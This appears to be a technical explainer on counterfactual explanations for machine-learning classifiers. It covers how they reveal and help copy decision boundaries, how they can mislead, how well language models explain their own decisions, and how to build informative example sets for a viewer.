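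Nearby examples can be useful even without a guarantee that they are the nearest. When the yes class is a box in $k$ dimensions, labels alone require a number of queries proportional to $k\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while adding nearby examples reduces this to at most the order of $\log(k/\varepsilon)$. With guaranteed nearest examples, two queries are enough, because querying from opposite corners of the space returns opposite corners of the box.

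In practice, methods for finding counterfactuals rarely find the nearest one exactly. In *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied counterfactuals whose error shrinks as the starting point approaches the boundary. The learner can then ask for a counterfactual of each counterfactual, and each answer is more accurate than the last. Suppose an input at distance $r$ gets a counterfactual within $r^2/4$ of the nearest boundary point. From a distance of 1/2, three queries bring the learner within about 0.0000002 of the boundary, which would take 21 rounds of halving. This depends on the error shrinking faster than the distance, which doesn't happen when a search stops at a fixed tolerance.

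### Curved boundaries and neural networks

If the boundary may curve, one exact nearest counterfactual no longer determines the whole boundary, but it still shows that every input closer to the starting point than the counterfactual has the same class as the starting point. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024) proved in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* that the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. Each counterfactual therefore reveals one boundary point and the boundary's orientation there, but not how the boundary continues.

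When the yes region is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its points, it lies entirely on one side of each tangent. With enough tangents, the region they enclose closely resembles the yes region. For $n$ randomly chosen queries and $d$ features, Dissanayake and Dutta showed that the average error shrinks at least as fast as

$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

once $n$ is large. With two features, doubling the number of queries cuts this figure to a quarter. With 21 features, halving it takes about a thousand times as many queries. In their tests on spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than this.

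A boundary that curves around the starting points is harder to map with counterfactuals. If the refused applicants form a disc surrounded by approved ones, two starting points close together near the centre can have counterfactuals far apart on the disc's edge, so evenly spaced queries leave gaps along the boundary.

Many neural networks use a simple unit called a ReLU, which makes their boundary a patchwork of flat pieces. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. One nearest counterfactual per cell is then enough, and the probability of recovering the whole boundary from $n$ random queries is at least

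$$1 - k(1 - v)^n.$$

Here $k$ is the number of cells that the boundary crosses. Each of these cells contains the nearest counterfactuals for some share of all inputs, and $v$ is the smallest such share. With $k = 100$ and $v = 0.01$, the formula guarantees nothing for the first 458 queries but guarantees more than 99% at 1,000. A more convoluted boundary makes $k$ larger and $v$ smaller, which explains why such a network is harder to copy. Nobody knows $k$ and $v$ for a real network, so the formula can't predict how many queries copying a particular one will take.

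A lender usually offers counterfactuals only to people it refuses. For a linear model, a random query then recovers the boundary only if it falls in the refusal region. If that region makes up 20% of the input space, ten random queries have an 89% chance of recovering the boundary.

People who copy a model usually train a second model on the first one's answers. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) did this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, treating counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples, and obtained faithful copies with few queries. But training tends to keep a boundary away from the examples on both sides. If the approved examples include counterfactuals right at the original boundary while the refused ones are far from it, the copy's boundary shifts into the refused region.

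Dissanayake and Dutta correct this by penalizing the copy for a counterfactual only if it gives that counterfactual less than a 50% chance of approval. They tested the method on neural networks trained on four datasets about income, credit and reoffending. With 400 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on 94% to 99% of test inputs, compared with 89% to 92% for the older method. The improvement came from using the fact that counterfactuals lie near the boundary.

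The same assumption can mislead when it is false. With one generator designed to make counterfactuals look realistic, the correction lowered agreement on randomly generated inputs from 85% to 78%. But retrieving the nearest real approved applicant worked about as well on test data as computing the exact nearest point.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is $x_2$ at most 0.4?", so its boundary consists of flat pieces, each at a right angle to a feature axis. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a method that copies such a model exactly.

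The method first obtains the counterfactual nearest to the centre of the input space. In the paper's example, the space is a unit square, and the counterfactual of (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4). Only $x_2$ has changed, so the tree must have a threshold at $x_2 = 0.4$. The method splits the square there and repeats the procedure in each part, considering only counterfactuals inside that part. In the upper part, it finds a threshold at $x_1 = 0.7$. When a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same class, and the method moves on. No number of labels could establish this, because a small region of the other class could always lie between the tested inputs.

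The method also works for random forests, which combine many trees. In the experiments, it needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact method for single trees, even though that method relied on the service to identify which branch each input reached. In the worst case, the method still needs many queries. A chessboard pattern requires one in every square, and ten features with four thresholds each can produce nearly ten million boxes.

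Khouna and colleagues also trained copies on counterfactuals as ordinary labelled examples, without using the fact that exact counterfactuals are the nearest possible. Varied counterfactuals that were not the nearest produced better copies than exact ones, a result they attribute to the variety.

### Why companies may see a risk

A company that charges for each prediction loses business if a customer can build a copy of its classifier. An attacker can also use a copy to search in private for inputs that the original misclassifies. Counterfactuals make copying easier because, as *DualCF* (2022) points out, they reveal where the boundary is and which features matter most. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes a study of security classifiers in which copies made with counterfactuals outperformed those made from predictions alone.

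Other explanations leak information too. According to *SoK*, one gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature, reveals all the weights of a linear model. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a copy of a classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned labels.

It is less clear how much a company gains by withholding explanations. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer counterfactuals restricted to a chosen box, which an attacker needs to copy trees perfectly. They also tested attacks that use explanations from two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, to copy classifiers for tabular data. Using an explanation's feature ranking to choose which features to vary was not consistently better than choosing at random. LIME's cut-off values for features did help,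 but attackers could estimate equally useful ones from their own data. An attack that used only predictions, and searched for the boundary between inputs of opposite classes, beat the published attack with full access to explanations by 7 percentage points on models with continuous features. These tests didn't include counterfactuals, and the attackers had some realistic data and knew what type of model they were copying.

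Someone might reconstruct a boundary for reasons other than stealing the model. Dissanayake and Dutta give the example of a person who wants to estimate their chances of getting a credit card before applying, because a formal application can lower their credit score.

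## When counterfactuals give a false picture of the boundary

A viewer can work out a linear classifier's boundary from one exact counterfactual because they know that the boundary is flat and that no closer input would change the classification. For most real classifiers, the viewer knows neither. The nearest counterfactual may lie where no real input falls, another method may return a different counterfactual, and the boundary may bend a short distance away. When a language model writes a counterfactual for its own decision, the change it describes may not alter its answer.

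### Counterfactuals far from real data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, often by so little that a person sees no difference. Attackers usually look for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and that is also the definition of a minimal counterfactual. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how closely the two searches match. For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a standard attack called DeepFool changes the input by

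$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w.$$

With squared straight-line distance and a target score of zero, the method of Wachter and colleagues approaches the same change when it puts more and more weight on reaching the target. The refused loan applicant has a score of −20, and the classifier's weights are 1 for income and −1 for debt, so the change raises income by 10 and lowers debt by 10. DeepFool would therefore return an income of 50 and a debt of 15, the same counterfactual as in the first section.

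Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on data about incomes and bail decisions. They ranked the features by how much each method changed them, then measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning identical order. Wachter and colleagues' method agreed with DeepFool and another attack at 0.88 to 0.97 on average. A second counterfactual method, which searches only among inputs that a generative model trained on the data can produce, agreed at 0.90 to 1.00 with an attack that searches the same way. Agreement between the two styles of search was lower, at 0.57 to 0.86. The rankings therefore depended more on whether a method searched among realistic inputs than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

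In a table of incomes and debts, the attacker's change may also be sensible advice. Photographs are a harder case, because an ordinarily trained network's boundary can be an imperceptible distance away in dozens of directions, as Paiton and colleagues found. The nearest counterfactual of a deer is then a second picture of the same deer with a different label. The two pictures form a perfect boundary pair, but a viewer can't see what separates them. (Pawelczyk and colleagues tested only tabular data, so their figures don't show how often this happens with images.)

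A counterfactual can also mislead when the change is easy to see. Suppose a flaw from training makes the lender's model also approve anyone with an income between 41 and 42 and a debt between 24 and 26. The nearest approved point to our applicant is now an income of 41 with an unchanged debt of 25. This counterfactual is valid and minimal, but a viewer who applies the recipe for flat boundaries will conclude that the model approves everyone who earns at least 41, even though it would refuse someone who earns 60 and owes 60.

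Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose a test for such pockets in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the boundary. If no approved applicant in the training data falls inside the pocket, the counterfactual at (41, 25) is unjustified. The test approximates the path with a chain of sampled points.

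1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly puts in another class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and ask the model for their classes.
3. Link points of the other class that are close together. Any point that a chain of links joins to the training example is justified.
4. Widen the search to the next-nearest training example, and so on. A group of points that stops growing before it reaches one is unjustified.

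With a random forest trained on reoffending data, 81% of the test inputs had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, and these made up an average of 27% of the counterfactuals in the neighbourhood. The share of inputs at risk also depends on the type of classifier; on Boston house-price data, it was 63% with a random forest and 29% with a support vector machine. Logistic regression has no pockets because its boundary is flat, so each side is a single connected region.

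Actual methods landed in these pockets less often than the figures above suggest. Laugel and colleagues ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs where at least a quarter of nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the reoffending data, 94% to 98% of the counterfactuals the methods returned were justified. The share was lowest on a small dataset of iris flowers, at 63% to 70%.

The best available remedy is to use real data in the search. Laugel and colleagues conclude that explanation methods still need the training examples, and their results suggest that a method can avoid pockets by accepting a somewhat larger change. Retrieving a real, correctly classified example of the other class avoids pockets altogether, though that example may be far from the boundary. An auditor of the lender would still want to know about the pocket, since it is part of the model's real boundary and an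 applicant may fall into it.

However, ongoing experiments mentioned by Laugel and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples pass the test for justification. An altered photograph of a deer may connect to real photographs of horses through a long chain of images that the network classifies as horses, even if nobody would recognize a horse in most of them. Realism therefore needs a separate check, such as a generative model that limits the search to plausible images.

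### Different methods, different counterfactuals

As the loan example showed, a counterfactual can change both income and debt or income alone, depending on the choice of distance. If debts varied more than incomes in the data, the counterfactual under the weighted distance would change only the debt, cutting it to 5. Someone told only "change your income" and someone told only "change your debt" could form quite different ideas of the rule.

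Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, measured how much such choices matter. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets, then explained 200 inputs per model with ten counterfactual methods and two other explanation methods, producing 192,000 explanations.

One example is a widowed 26-year-old woman whom a model predicts to earn less than $50,000 a year. Two counterfactual methods changed only her capital gains, and a third changed her capital gains and her age. A fourth changed ten of her fourteen features, including her sex, education and country of origin. A fifth changed her to a never-married man whose recorded family relationship was "wife". Another method found no counterfactual.

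The study used two measures of how freely someone could pick an explanation to suit their purpose. The first is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, which averaged 99.6% across the ten counterfactual methods. A lender whose model relies on sex could therefore nearly always find a counterfactual that doesn't mention it. The second is the share of features that at least one explanation includes, which averaged 62% for the random forests and 63% for the neural networks.

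The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the sparsest of the ten methods changes only about 15% of the features on average, so it leaves out roughly 85% even without any disagreement. The measure also treats features one at a time, so it doesn't show how often a single explanation could hide both sex and race. The second figure doesn't prove that the model uses sex, because when a method changes ten features at once, sex may be one of the unnecessary changes.

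The goal of the search explains part of the disagreement. Methods that looked only for small changes together covered 36% to 37% of the features, while those that also aimed for plausible inputs covered 58% to 59%. Brughmans and colleagues attribute this gap to the number of features that each kind of method changes. The dataset made a large difference, but the type of classifier made hardly any.

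Each counterfactual that changes the model's answer is still correct, since it identifies a real input on the other side of the boundary. To keep counterfactuals from misleading viewers, a lender should disclose which method it used, which distance the method minimized and how it selected the explanation it shows. A viewer who knows the distance can tell in what sense the counterfactual is the closest. However, a lender could still choose a convenient method in advance and disclose it. Showing several counterfactuals would make this harder, as the next section discusses.

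### Properties that no method can combine

A better method may not settle the disagreement, because no method can have every property that people might want from counterfactual explanations. Amgoud and Cooper list nine such properties and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. Some of the conflicts are less obvious than others, which follow almost directly from the definitions. For example, a non-empty explanation can't consist only of values the input already has and also only of values it lacks.

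A classifier that recommends outings picks the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading.

- Every decision gets an explanation.
- The explanation consists of facts about the present case.
- Any change to all of those facts would change the answer.

The temperature doesn't explain the decision, because on a mild day the answer would still be the cinema. The friend's hobby doesn't explain it either, because on a freezing day the answer would also be the cinema for a friend who likes climbing. Naming both facts doesn't help, because the answer is also the cinema on a mild day with a friend who likes skiing. So no explanation of this decision meets the second and third demands, and a method that requires both can't explain the decision.

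A staircase light with two switches shows another conflict. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. If both are down, raising either one turns the light on only while the other stays down, so no new switch position guarantees light by itself. A method therefore can't always give an explanation that lists only new values and guarantees a different answer whatever happens to the remaining features.

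Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods lack this guarantee. These methods return new values that change the answer while everything else stays the same. On the freezing day, changing the friend's hobby from reading to skiing changes the answer from the cinema to the mountain. Anyone who concludes that friends who like skiing always go to the mountain will be wrong on a mild day, because the answer also depends on the temperature, which the counterfactual left unchanged.

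The impossibility results don't explain the disagreement that Brughmans and colleagues measured, because every method that returns a changed input with a different class produces this same weak kind of explanation. The methods differ in which one they select. Another of Amgoud and Cooper's results is more relevant. For classifiers written as logical formulas, checking that a counterfactual is valid is quick, but checking that no closer one exists is co-NP-complete, so no known method can always do it quickly. Practical searches often return an approximation, and a viewer can't easily tell how good it is.

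### The boundary beyond one input

Even an exact, realistic counterfactual shows the boundary only near one input. Compare the earlier model, which outputs yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$, with a model that applies the same threshold up to $x_1 = 6$ but requires $x_2 \ge 7$ beyond it. The nearest counterfactual to (2, 8) is (2, 4) under both models, but at (8, 5) the first model outputs yes and the second outputs no. The two models also have the same accuracy if the test data contain no inputs where they disagree. A counterfactual for (5, 8) would have shown the difference, because the corner of the second model's boundary is only about 1.4 units away.

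In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) studied how much models of similar accuracy differ in this way. Each model had a pretrained encoder, which turns a picture or text into a list of numbers, and a linear classifier that works on those numbers. They moved each input's list of numbers towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius and number of steps, and recorded whether the classifier's answer changed.

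They related the results to two quantities. The first is the approximate distance to the boundary,

$$d \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert \nabla g(z)\rVert},$$

where $z$ is the list of numbers and $g$ is the gap between the two highest class scores. (The approximation is exact when the boundary is flat.) The second is local support, the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the target class. A small value means that real members of that class are close by.

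On handwritten digits, classifiers built on two encoders differed in accuracy by one percentage point, but the share of inputs for which the search could change the classifier's answer differed by 65 points. For film reviews, the accuracies were the same to two decimal places, but the shares differed by 19 points. These comparisons are weakened by the search's use of the same radius for every encoder, since a unit of distance may not mean the same in one encoder's numbers as in another's.

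A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear classifier from different random starting weights. With one encoder for film reviews, accuracy stayed the same to two decimal places while the success rate varied by up to 33 points. Across all the datasets and encoders, the success rate varied by 6 to 59 points, while accuracy usually changed by 3 points or less.

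The position of the boundary may not account for the whole effect. This search takes larger steps when the classifier has larger weights, but doubling all the weights would not move the boundary. Success within a fixed number of steps can therefore change while the boundary stays the same. Gemou and colleagues did find that the ranking of models was broadly stable across search settings, although changing the step size affected it more than changing the optimizer did.

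They also separated changes of answer that ended near real examples of the new class from those that ended in sparse regions, and found that models differed in this too. Distance to the boundary predicted the search's success much better than accuracy did, and adding local support improved the prediction further. The boundary can be close in a direction with hardly any data, and a counterfactual found there is weak evidence of how the model treats ordinary inputs.

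One suggested remedy is a search that also penalizes distance from nearby examples of the target class. For one handwritten 8, the ordinary search failed to change the classifier's answer to 3, while the new search succeeded and ended about half as far from the real 3s. The new search also adjusted its radius and step size, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The result is a list of numbers inside the network, which may not correspond to any picture.

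A counterfactual that stays close to the data is more relevant to ordinary inputs, but it still doesn't show the rest of the boundary. To see more of it, a viewer needs counterfactuals from other starting points. A company that retrains its model should also recompute its explanations, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can act as a classifier, for instance by reading a description of a house and predicting whether it costs more than $1.5 million. It can also write its own counterfactual when someone asks what would have changed its answer. It does this without running a search, so the explanation is only as accurate as the model's predictions of its own behaviour.

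*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with three small artificial datasets. The first described people by age and education, and the model predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. The second described houses by area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The third described patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model predicted whether they had heart disease. Each dataset contained every possible combination of its feature values, so Mayne and colleagues could ask a model about all of them and obtain its complete decision boundary and the true nearest counterfactual for every input.

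They tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. After a model made a prediction, they asked it to revise the input so that its answer would be the opposite. They checked whether the revision was valid by submitting it in a fresh context, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer. They measured overshoot as the extra distance beyond the nearest valid counterfactual, on a scale where 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other.

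Each model answered under two instructions. The first was only to give a counterfactual. The second was to make the smallest possible change, and it included an explanation of how distance would be measured. The results for o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, were as follows.

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible inputs | 1,920 | 1,600 | 1,936 |
| Average overshoot, simply asked | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
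| Exactly the nearest, simply asked | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Average overshoot of valid answers, asked for the smallest change | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exactly the nearest, asked for the smallest change | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

When simply asked for a counterfactual, o3 always gave a valid one, but it was often trivial. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This answer is correct but almost useless, because it doesn't show what smaller change would have been enough.

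When asked for the smallest change, the models made the opposite error. On the income data, they usually changed the input too little to cross the boundary, and average validity across the seven models fell from 97% to 36%. The fourth row of the table shows small overshoots, but it covers only the valid answers, which tended to come from inputs already close to the boundary.

In the earlier example, suppose a model outputs yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$. An explanation of its answer for (5, 8) might offer (0, 0) or (5, 6) as a counterfactual. The first leaves the boundary almost as uncertain as a typical example would. The second is worse because the model also outputs yes for (5, 6), so a viewer who trusts the explanation will wrongly expect a no for (5, 5).

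Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failure. The boundary was steady when they reworded the prediction task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, with 91% of the model's invalid counterfactuals staying invalid under every wording. Difficulty with the distance measure can't fully explain the failure either. Given four candidate inputs, o3 picked the closest one in all 1,000 trials, although the models without special training in reasoning did so in only 58% to 72%. Other distance measures and 20 wordings of the request produced the same trade-off.

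The written reasoning of one DeepSeek-R1 model is a better clue. In 30 randomly chosen cases, it contained competent comparisons of distance but no attempt to predict the model's own answer to the revised input, and it read as though some other model would make the decision. Instructing the model to predict its own answers step by step raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

According to Mayne and colleagues, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) found that self-generated counterfactuals are usually valid, but did not test whether they are minimal. This omission gave a more favourable impression of the counterfactuals. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on editing film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own answers would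 change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its performance. The two results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as a billion parameters, and changing "terrible" to "great" is an easy way to reverse a judgement about a review. Kalyvas and colleagues judged minimality by how much of the original text survived, since nobody can list every possible review to find the nearest one that would change the answer. A high success rate on their test therefore doesn't show that a model can locate its boundary.

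The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with complete datasets on newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does report that self-explanations help to predict a model's behaviour. It used real rows from tabular datasets that differ from the original in only a few features. But an explanation could improve such predictions on average and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

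Mayne and colleagues suspect that models lack this skill because their training never rewards it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tried to train a similar one. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in a model, edited the prompt and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

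Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on thousands of such results to predict, yes or no, whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. The models' predictions improved on new cases, including prompts from a source not used in training. The study didn't test whether the models could find the smallest edit that works, which is harder than predicting the effect of a proposed edit. But a model that could reliably predict those effects could use its predictions to check its own candidate edits.

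For now, testing the counterfactual is safer than trusting it. Submitting the revised input in a fresh context takes one query and shows whether the counterfactual is valid. If it is valid but far away, repeatedly halving the interval between the original and revised inputs will find a point on the boundary. With 20 possible floor areas and the other features held fixed, five queries are enough. This point may not be the nearest one, but its accuracy doesn't depend on the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

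## What a set of examples should contain

Learning theory has an exact standard for a good set of examples. A teaching set is a collection of labelled examples that only one candidate rule fits. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how hard a family of rules is to teach by its teaching dimension, which is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples. A teaching set must work for any learner who sticks to rules that fit the examples, so a teacher and a learner cannot agree on a code in which, say, the input (1, 1) stands for a particular rule.

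### How small a teaching set can be

In the earlier example, the model outputs yes whenever $x_2 \ge 4$, and the viewer is also considering the rules $x_1 \ge 4$, $x_2 \ge 7$ and $x_1 + x_2 \ge 9$. Six typical examples eliminated only one of these other rules. A teacher who knew which rules the viewer was considering could eliminate all three with one example, (2, 6), which is neither typical nor at the boundary. The model outputs yes for this input, and the other three rules all output no.

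If the viewer considers every possible threshold on $x_2$, one example is no longer enough. Suppose $x_2$ comes in steps of 0.1. The yes example (5, 4) shows that the threshold is at most 4, and the no example (5, 3.9) shows that it is above 3.9, so the rule must be $x_2 \ge 4$. If $x_2$ is continuous, a boundary pair like this leaves a gap, but the teacher can make it as narrow as they like. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares this with learning a threshold without a teacher. With $n$ random examples, the error is on the order of $1/n$. A learner who chooses which inputs to ask about can reduce it to about $1/2^n$, while a teacher can make it as small as they like with two examples.

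If the boundary can tilt and both features take whole values from 0 to 9, the teaching set for $x_2 \ge 4$ consists of (0, 4) and (9, 4), which get a yes, and (0, 3) and (9, 3), which get a no. These are two boundary pairs, one at each end of the boundary. Any straight line that separates the yes examples from the no examples classifies all 100 inputs as the model does. Alekseyev, Basova and Zolotykh (2013), in *On the minimal teaching sets of two-dimensional threshold functions*, note that the smallest teaching set for a straight-line rule on a grid always has three or four examples, and prove that the average size approaches 3.5 as the grid grows.

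A viewer who also considers rules made of two straight lines is much harder to teach. Two parallel lines close together can separate any single input from the rest of the grid, so teaching the rule "always no" requires showing all 100 inputs. *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions* (2015) proves that the teaching dimension of such rules equals the number of inputs in the grid for grids of two or more dimensions.

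Goldman and Kearns give an extreme example of how much the list of candidate rules matters. Suppose a lender has 1,000 possible applicants, and the viewer thinks it either approves all of them or refuses exactly one. If the lender approves everyone, the teacher has to show all 1,000 approvals, because any applicant left out might be the one it refuses. If the viewer already knows that the lender refuses someone, showing that one refusal is enough.

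In principle, a teacher can find the smallest set by listing the rival rules that each example eliminates, then choosing the fewest examples that together eliminate them all. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard in general. A common shortcut is to repeatedly pick the example that eliminates the most remaining rivals. The resulting set can be larger than necessary, but only by a factor that grows logarithmically with the number of rivals.

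### The parts of a practical set

Teaching sets also show why different kinds of example belong together. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, and the model outputs yes only if three of them are present. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* cites Goldman and Kearns's result that a rule requiring $r$ of $n$ features takes

$$\min(r + 2,\ n + 1)$$

examples to teach. Here that makes 5 examples, out of 1,024 possible inputs. One is any yes example. Another keeps the three required features and changes the other seven. The model still outputs yes, so this semifactual eliminates every rule that requires any of the seven. The rest are three counterfactuals, each of which removes one required feature and gets a no. With a hundred features, three of them required, five examples would still do.

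Nobody can list every rule that a viewer might think a real classifier follows, so a practical set of examples has to rule out the likely wrong ones. The table shows such a set for the lender that approves applicants whose income exceeds their debt by at least 35, in thousands of dollars. Suppose the lender also records how many years applicants have lived at their address, which the model ignores. Years at address is 1 in every example except the semifactual. Each wrong rule in the table fits all the examples in the rows above it.

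| Part of the set | Example | Wrong rule it eliminates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples of each class | Income 100, debt 15: approve. Income 25, debt 50: refuse | Approve anyone who owes more than they earn |
| Boundary pair | Income 60, debt 25: approve. Income 59.9, debt 25: refuse | Approve from an income of 50 |
| Counterfactual in another direction | Income 40, debt 5: approve | Approve from an income of 60 |
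| Semifactual | Income 59.9, debt 25, 20 years at the address: refuse | Count each extra year at the address as $1,000 of income |
| Unusual member | Income 500, debt 450: approve | Use the lender's rule, but refuse anyone who owes over 200 |

The semifactual is very informative because it starts next to the boundary. If each extra year at the address counted as $w$ thousand dollars of income, 19 extra years would add $19w$ to the score. The refused applicant in the boundary pair is only 0.1 short, so $w$ must be less than 0.1/19, or about $5 of income per year. If the semifactual had started from the original applicant, who is 20 short, the limit would have been about $1,050. Making the same change to the approved applicant in the pair rules out a negative weight.

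This suggests an order for assembling a set.

1. Choose one or two prototypes for each class that the set covers.
2. Find a counterfactual for each important foil class, then keep halving the interval between it and the starting input until only a boundary pair remains.
3. Repeat this with changes to other features.
4. From both sides of a pair, make a large change to each remaining feature. If the answer stays the same, the result is a semifactual. If it changes, the feature matters and the result is another counterfactual.
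5. Add a few real inputs that the prototypes represent badly, such as MMD-critic's criticisms, and show the model's answer for each.

### Counterfactuals in several directions

DiCE, the method introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ of an input $x$ at the same time. It minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{dist}(c_i, c_j)}.$$

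The first term penalizes counterfactuals that don't reach the target class $y$. It drops to zero once the model's score is far enough past the threshold, so moving a counterfactual further doesn't reduce the penalty. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the input. The third rewards diversity with a determinant, as MMD-critic does for criticisms. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, the determinant is $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, which grows as they move apart.

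Suppose an applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 25, and the first counterfactual raises the income to 60. DiCE measures the distance between two points by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, here 20 for income and 10 for debt, and averaging the results. If the second counterfactual has an income of 59 and a debt of 24, the pair's diversity is 0.13. If it has an income of 40 and a debt of 5, the diversity is 0.84. This second option is farther from the applicant, but its total loss is still lower. With the paper's settings of $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the distance and diversity terms add up to −0.47, compared with 0.12 for the first option. DiCE therefore favors the pair that shows the applicant could get the loan by either raising income or reducing debt.

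Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about incomes, loans, credit risk and bail. Almost all the counterfactuals it returned were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten per input. Simpler versions without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew, and on the bail data these versions never found more than six for any input.

Showing several diverse counterfactuals also makes it harder to hide that a model uses a particular feature. For a Black woman who the model predicted would reoffend, one of DiCE's four counterfactuals changed only her race. But making counterfactuals diverse often means changing several features at once. For a 22-year-old woman with a predicted income below $50,000, each of the four changed three or four of her eight features, so a viewer can't tell which changes were necessary.

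In their second test, Mothilal and colleagues measured how well the examples show the boundary near an input. They built a nearest-neighbour classifier from the input and its counterfactuals, as a stand-in for a person who guesses by similarity. They drew 1,000 random points around the input and compared this classifier's predictions with the model's. Their baseline was LIME, which fits a linear model to 5,000 labelled samples near the input. They scored both with F1, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of the counterfactual class and seldom includes anything else.

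With four counterfactuals per input on the income data, DiCE had an F1 score of 0.44 on the points closest to the input, compared with 0.19 for LIME. DiCE also scored higher in most other settings. On the loan data with ten counterfactuals, it scored lower than LIME because it missed many members of the counterfactual class. Still, 61% of the points it assigned to that class belonged there, compared with 19% for LIME. Scores rose quickly with the first few counterfactuals, and Mothilal and colleagues suggest that two may be enough on these datasets.

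Diversity itself contributed little to these scores, since the versions without the diversity term did about as well except on the loan data. A score of 0.44 is also modest for a viewer who is supposed to have learned the local boundary. The test didn't include a set of typical examples, so it doesn't measure how much counterfactuals improve on them.

One reason may be that a nearest-neighbour reader misplaces the boundary when a counterfactual is exact. Given the refused applicant (40, 25) and the nearest approved point (50, 15), this reader puts the boundary halfway between them, where income exceeds debt by only 25. A counterfactual at (60, 5), twice as far away, would have put it in the right place. A counterfactual that overshoots can therefore score better on the test. If the refused applicant (49.9, 15.1) is added, the reader places the boundary between two nearly identical inputs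 and is only about $100 off the lender's rule everywhere. A boundary pair is thus useful even to someone who doesn't know that counterfactuals are supposed to be minimal. But the direction of the pair matters, because incomes of 60 and 59.9 with the same debt would lead this reader to a boundary that depends on income alone. The set would then also need a pair that differs in debt.

### Close and varied texts

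DiCE measures diversity by the distance between counterfactuals. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, measure it by the difference between the changes that lead to them. They add texts to the set one at a time, and each time choose the one with the highest value of

$$\lambda \times \text{similarity to the input} + (1 - \lambda) \times \text{average cosine distance between changes}.$$

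In the loan example, raising income by 20 and raising it by 40 are changes in the same direction, so the cosine distance between them is 0. Raising income and cutting debt are changes at right angles, so the cosine distance between them is 1. This measure better suits the aim of showing the boundary in several directions.

Cai and colleagues select factual examples in the same way, separately from the counterfactuals. In one case, a classifier labelled the review title "i love this story" positive. The factual examples included "i love this guitar", and the counterfactuals included "i own this guitar" and "i hate the story". "Guitar" and "story" each appear in both classes, and the two guitar titles differ only in the verb.

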